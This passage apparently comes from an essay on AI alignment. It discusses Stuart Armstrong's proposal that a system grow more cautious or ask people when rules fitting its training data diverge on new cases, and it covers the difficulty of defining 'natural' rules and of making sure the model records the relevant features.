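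Armstrong proposed that a system should become more cautious at such points, or ask people what they want. This resembles the definition of novelty as disagreement between functions that fit the training data, but here the system can gain new features after training. His proposal would also avoid some needless caution, because if the cubes only came in a new shade of red, both the colour rule and the shape rule would still count them. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes the next task, extending a concept sensibly to new cases, such as deciding whether an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

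The definition needs the word "natural". "Count every red object except this one" also fits the training data, so if we allowed all such rules, every new object would splinter the goal. Armstrong's proposal therefore needs a standard for which rules are natural, which is the problem Quine and Lewis were trying to solve.

This also requires the system's model to include the relevant feature. Suppose a system has seen only black cats and white dogs and records only their colour. It would treat a white cat as an ordinary dog, and its model would not splinter. If the system later starts to record shape, the conflict appears and it can ask for help, but a search may already have exploited the confusion.
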